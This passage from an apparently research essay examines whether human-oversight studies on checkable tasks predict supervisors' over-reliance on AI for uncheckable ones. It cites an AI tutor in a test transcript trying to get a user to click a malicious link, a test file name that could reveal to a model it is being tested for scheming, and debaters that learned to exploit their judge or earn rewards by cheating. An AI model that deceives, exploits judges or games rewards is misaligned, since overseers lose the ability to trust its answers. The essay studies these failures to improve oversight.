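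The researchers tested the system on 37 website projects, each with a hidden list of requirements based on a real site. The score is the share of those requirements that the specification met.

| Model writing the specification | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

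The largest gain Zhou and colleagues report, 54%, compares the last two figures for Gemini. But conversation had made Gemini's specifications worse. Compared with asking no questions, the gain was only 19% for Gemini and about 4% for Claude. An AI with access to the hidden requirements played the users, and another AI did most of the marking. The results are therefore better evidence that the system can extract known preferences than that real non-experts could use it to supervise an AI.

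The test didn't measure over-reliance or under-reliance, because users never had to accept or reject the result. Researchers could ask users at the end to approve or reject each part of the specification, and could then compare those decisions with the hidden list.

### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

Every task in a sandwiching study has an answer key, so if an oversight method reduces over-reliance to 20% in the study, that can't establish that it would do about as well on tasks nobody can check.

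Results don't always carry over, even from one checkable task to another. Xu and colleagues tested a second method. The AI split each question into subtasks, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the AI combined the answers. The next table uses majority votes on the low-confidence items.

| Task | Items | People alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% |
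| Fact-finding | 20 | 45% | 55% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 0% |

In one of the deception transcripts, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The system divided the transcript into ten subtasks about things like weeds and keeping cats away, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The numbers of items are small, but a researcher who tested the method only on stories and fact-finding would have had no warning of this failure.

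One reason to doubt the inference is that the errors may be different. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an AI agent that writes a test for whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

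Sandwiching studies also differ in that they usually score one answer at a time, while deciding whether a model is safe requires combining many results. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time, but if all three depend on the same false assumption, the figure could be 10%. A supervisor who judged each test correctly but wrongly assumed independence could therefore underestimate the chance that all three miss it by a factor of 100. The supervisor would also have far more to read, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no literature on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated research produces.

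Another limitation is that none of the debate or adviser experiments described here trained a model to persuade the study's judges. A model trained on those judges' approval might find arguments that persuade them even when its answer is wrong, as in the table at the start of this section. Researchers can test for this by training models this way on checkable tasks and measuring over-reliance before and after. Carro and colleagues cite two recent studies of this kind, with mixed results. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, training through debate made a model less likely to earn rewards by cheating than training on an AI's direct feedback did.

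Supervisors of stronger AI may also lack a different kind of knowledge than supervisors in sandwiching experiments do. A layperson judging a legal answer lacks knowledge that lawyers have, and can find some of it online. On a task beyond all human experts, the missing knowledge may not exist anywhere outside the AI. Defenders of sandwiching can reply that the size of the gap between supervisor and model is what matters, and that researchers can vary it. But on a task without an answer key, researchers can't measure that gap or establish that a critic outperforms the judge, which is the condition Elasky and colleagues identified. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to such tasks.

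In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) offer a reply that doesn't depend on past behaviour. If each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI does, passing enough checks puts an upper limit on over-reliance.

For example, suppose an AI claims that multiplying two large grids of numbers, A and B, gives a third grid, C. Repeating the multiplication would take a person far too long, but they can choose a random column r of 0s and 1s and check whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less work. A wrong C has at most a 50% chance of passing this check, so it has at most about a 3% chance of passing five checks, each with a new random column.

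People also make mistakes when checking. Suppose they get 2% of checks wrong, in either direction. A wrong C then passes all five checks at most 3.5% of the time, and a correct C passes them about 90% of the time. With ten checks, the figures are 0.1% and 82%. More checks reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, because each one is another chance to reject a correct answer.

This is a strong reply for tasks that have such checks, but many important tasks don't. Nobody knows how likely a randomly chosen question is to expose a flaw in an argument that a new model is safe. The error rates of real people are also assumed, since Zhang and colleagues ran their simulations with AI systems on both sides.

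### Which reference answers could test the inference

Delayed resolution provides the most direct test, because people make their decisions while nobody can check them. Mathematicians could judge AI proofs that other people will later translate into a formal language, along with similar proofs that experts have already marked. Half would work alone and half would read a debate about each proof. The results might look like this:

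| Over-reliance | Proofs with a known verdict | Proofs checked later |
|---|---|---|
| Without debate | 60% | 70% |
| With debate | 45% | 68% |

Here debate reduces over-reliance by 15 percentage points on the proofs with a known verdict but by only 2 on the others, so most of its benefit does not carry over. The researchers would need about 425 independent decisions on wrong proofs in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this 13-point difference. If 30% of the proofs are wrong, that means about 5,700 decisions in total. Cheaper tasks, such as forecasts or predictions of laboratory results, would be more practical for a first study. The proofs that somebody eventually checks may also be easier than those that nobody ever checks.

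Researchers can use contradictions between an AI's answers to test the inference from checkable tasks on questions that will never have an answer key. People's decisions about whether to accept the contradictory answers give a range for over-reliance. Suppose the range is 40% to 90%, as in the earlier example, but the same people accepted only 20% of wrong answers on checkable tasks. Their behaviour on those tasks is then a poor guide to their behaviour on these questions. If the range included 20%, the result would be inconclusive. Peer prediction is a possible but untested alternative.

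With an expert panel, researchers can study how over-reliance changes as the knowledge gap grows. They could give the same AI answers to laypeople, students and specialists from a neighbouring field, with and without the oversight method being tested. If the method helps the specialists but not the laypeople, it will probably help less as models move further ahead of their supervisors. Partitioned supervision would let researchers include questions that no single expert can answer.

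Planted errors are less suitable because people can plant only mistakes they have thought of. Researchers can partly address this by collecting errors that experienced reviewers approved and somebody discovered later, such as a test whose file name revealed that it was a test. They could plant these errors in new work and measure whether supervisors accept them more often than ordinary errors. If supervisors accepted them much more often, that would suggest that results based on ordinary errors underestimate over-reliance on AI when it makes mistakes that reviewers usually miss.
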